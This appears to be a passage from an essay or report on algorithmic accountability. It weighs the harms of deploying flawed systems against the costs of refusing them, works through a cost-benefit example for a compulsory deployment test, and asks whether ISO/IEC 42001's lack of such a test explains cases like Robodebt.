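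When an agency buys a system, its supplier can escape the consequences altogether. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose care its algorithm had cut, while hundreds of others received nothing. The organisation that developed the algorithm paid nothing. Johnson and colleagues also describe how the predictive policing company PredPol changed its name after Los Angeles stopped using its product, and kept contracts with other cities, each of which had to discover the problems for itself.

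### The costs of refusing

Refusing to deploy a model can also harm people, but they are harder to find. A patient whose illness a rejected model would have caught doesn't know the model existed, and no incident database will list the case.

Repairing a flawed model is sometimes a reasonable alternative to abandoning it. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from Epic to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. After independent researchers found flaws in it, Epic rebuilt it with different inputs and a different target, and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' data. If the new version works, abandoning sepsis prediction would have been a mistake.

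Whether a compulsory deployment test would do more good than harm depends on how many proposals are bad. Suppose 20 out of 100 proposed systems are bad, each bad system would cost society €1 million, and each good one would bring a benefit of €300,000. A test that stops half the bad systems and a tenth of the good ones prevents €10 million of harm and forgoes €2.4 million of benefit, so it is clearly worthwhile. If only 5 of the 100 are bad, the same test prevents €2.5 million of harm on average but forgoes €2.85 million of benefit, so it does slightly more harm than good. Nobody knows the real proportions, and they surely differ between welfare fraud detection and spam filters. This favours a demanding test for systems that can do serious harm and a very light one for the rest.

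### What the omission can explain

Blaming a harm on the omission requires showing that the organisation followed a standard, that a deployment test in that standard would have changed the decision, and that a different decision would have prevented the harm. Robodebt meets only the last condition with any certainty. It began eight years before ISO/IEC 42001 was published, and its managers ignored the law, so they might well have ignored a standard too. The Dutch model also predates the standard, and stopping it would have prevented only part of the damage.

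The abandonment studies don't establish the link either. Chappidi and Singh found that few respondents had a formal process for deciding whether to build, but they didn't compare organisations that follow a standard with those that don't. Their respondents might have had no process even if every standard required one.

Because of the omission, an organisation can earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without giving a reason for having a system or comparing it with doing nothing, and a buyer can't learn from the certificate whether it did either. This probably matters most in honest but busy organisations, which would justify deploying a system if a standard required it but might otherwise never get round to it.

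No study seems to have compared similar organisations working under standards with and without a deployment test. Researchers could start with public agencies, recording every proposal before and after a test became compulsory and following both those that went ahead and those that didn't. They would need access to the rejected proposals, which agencies rarely publish.
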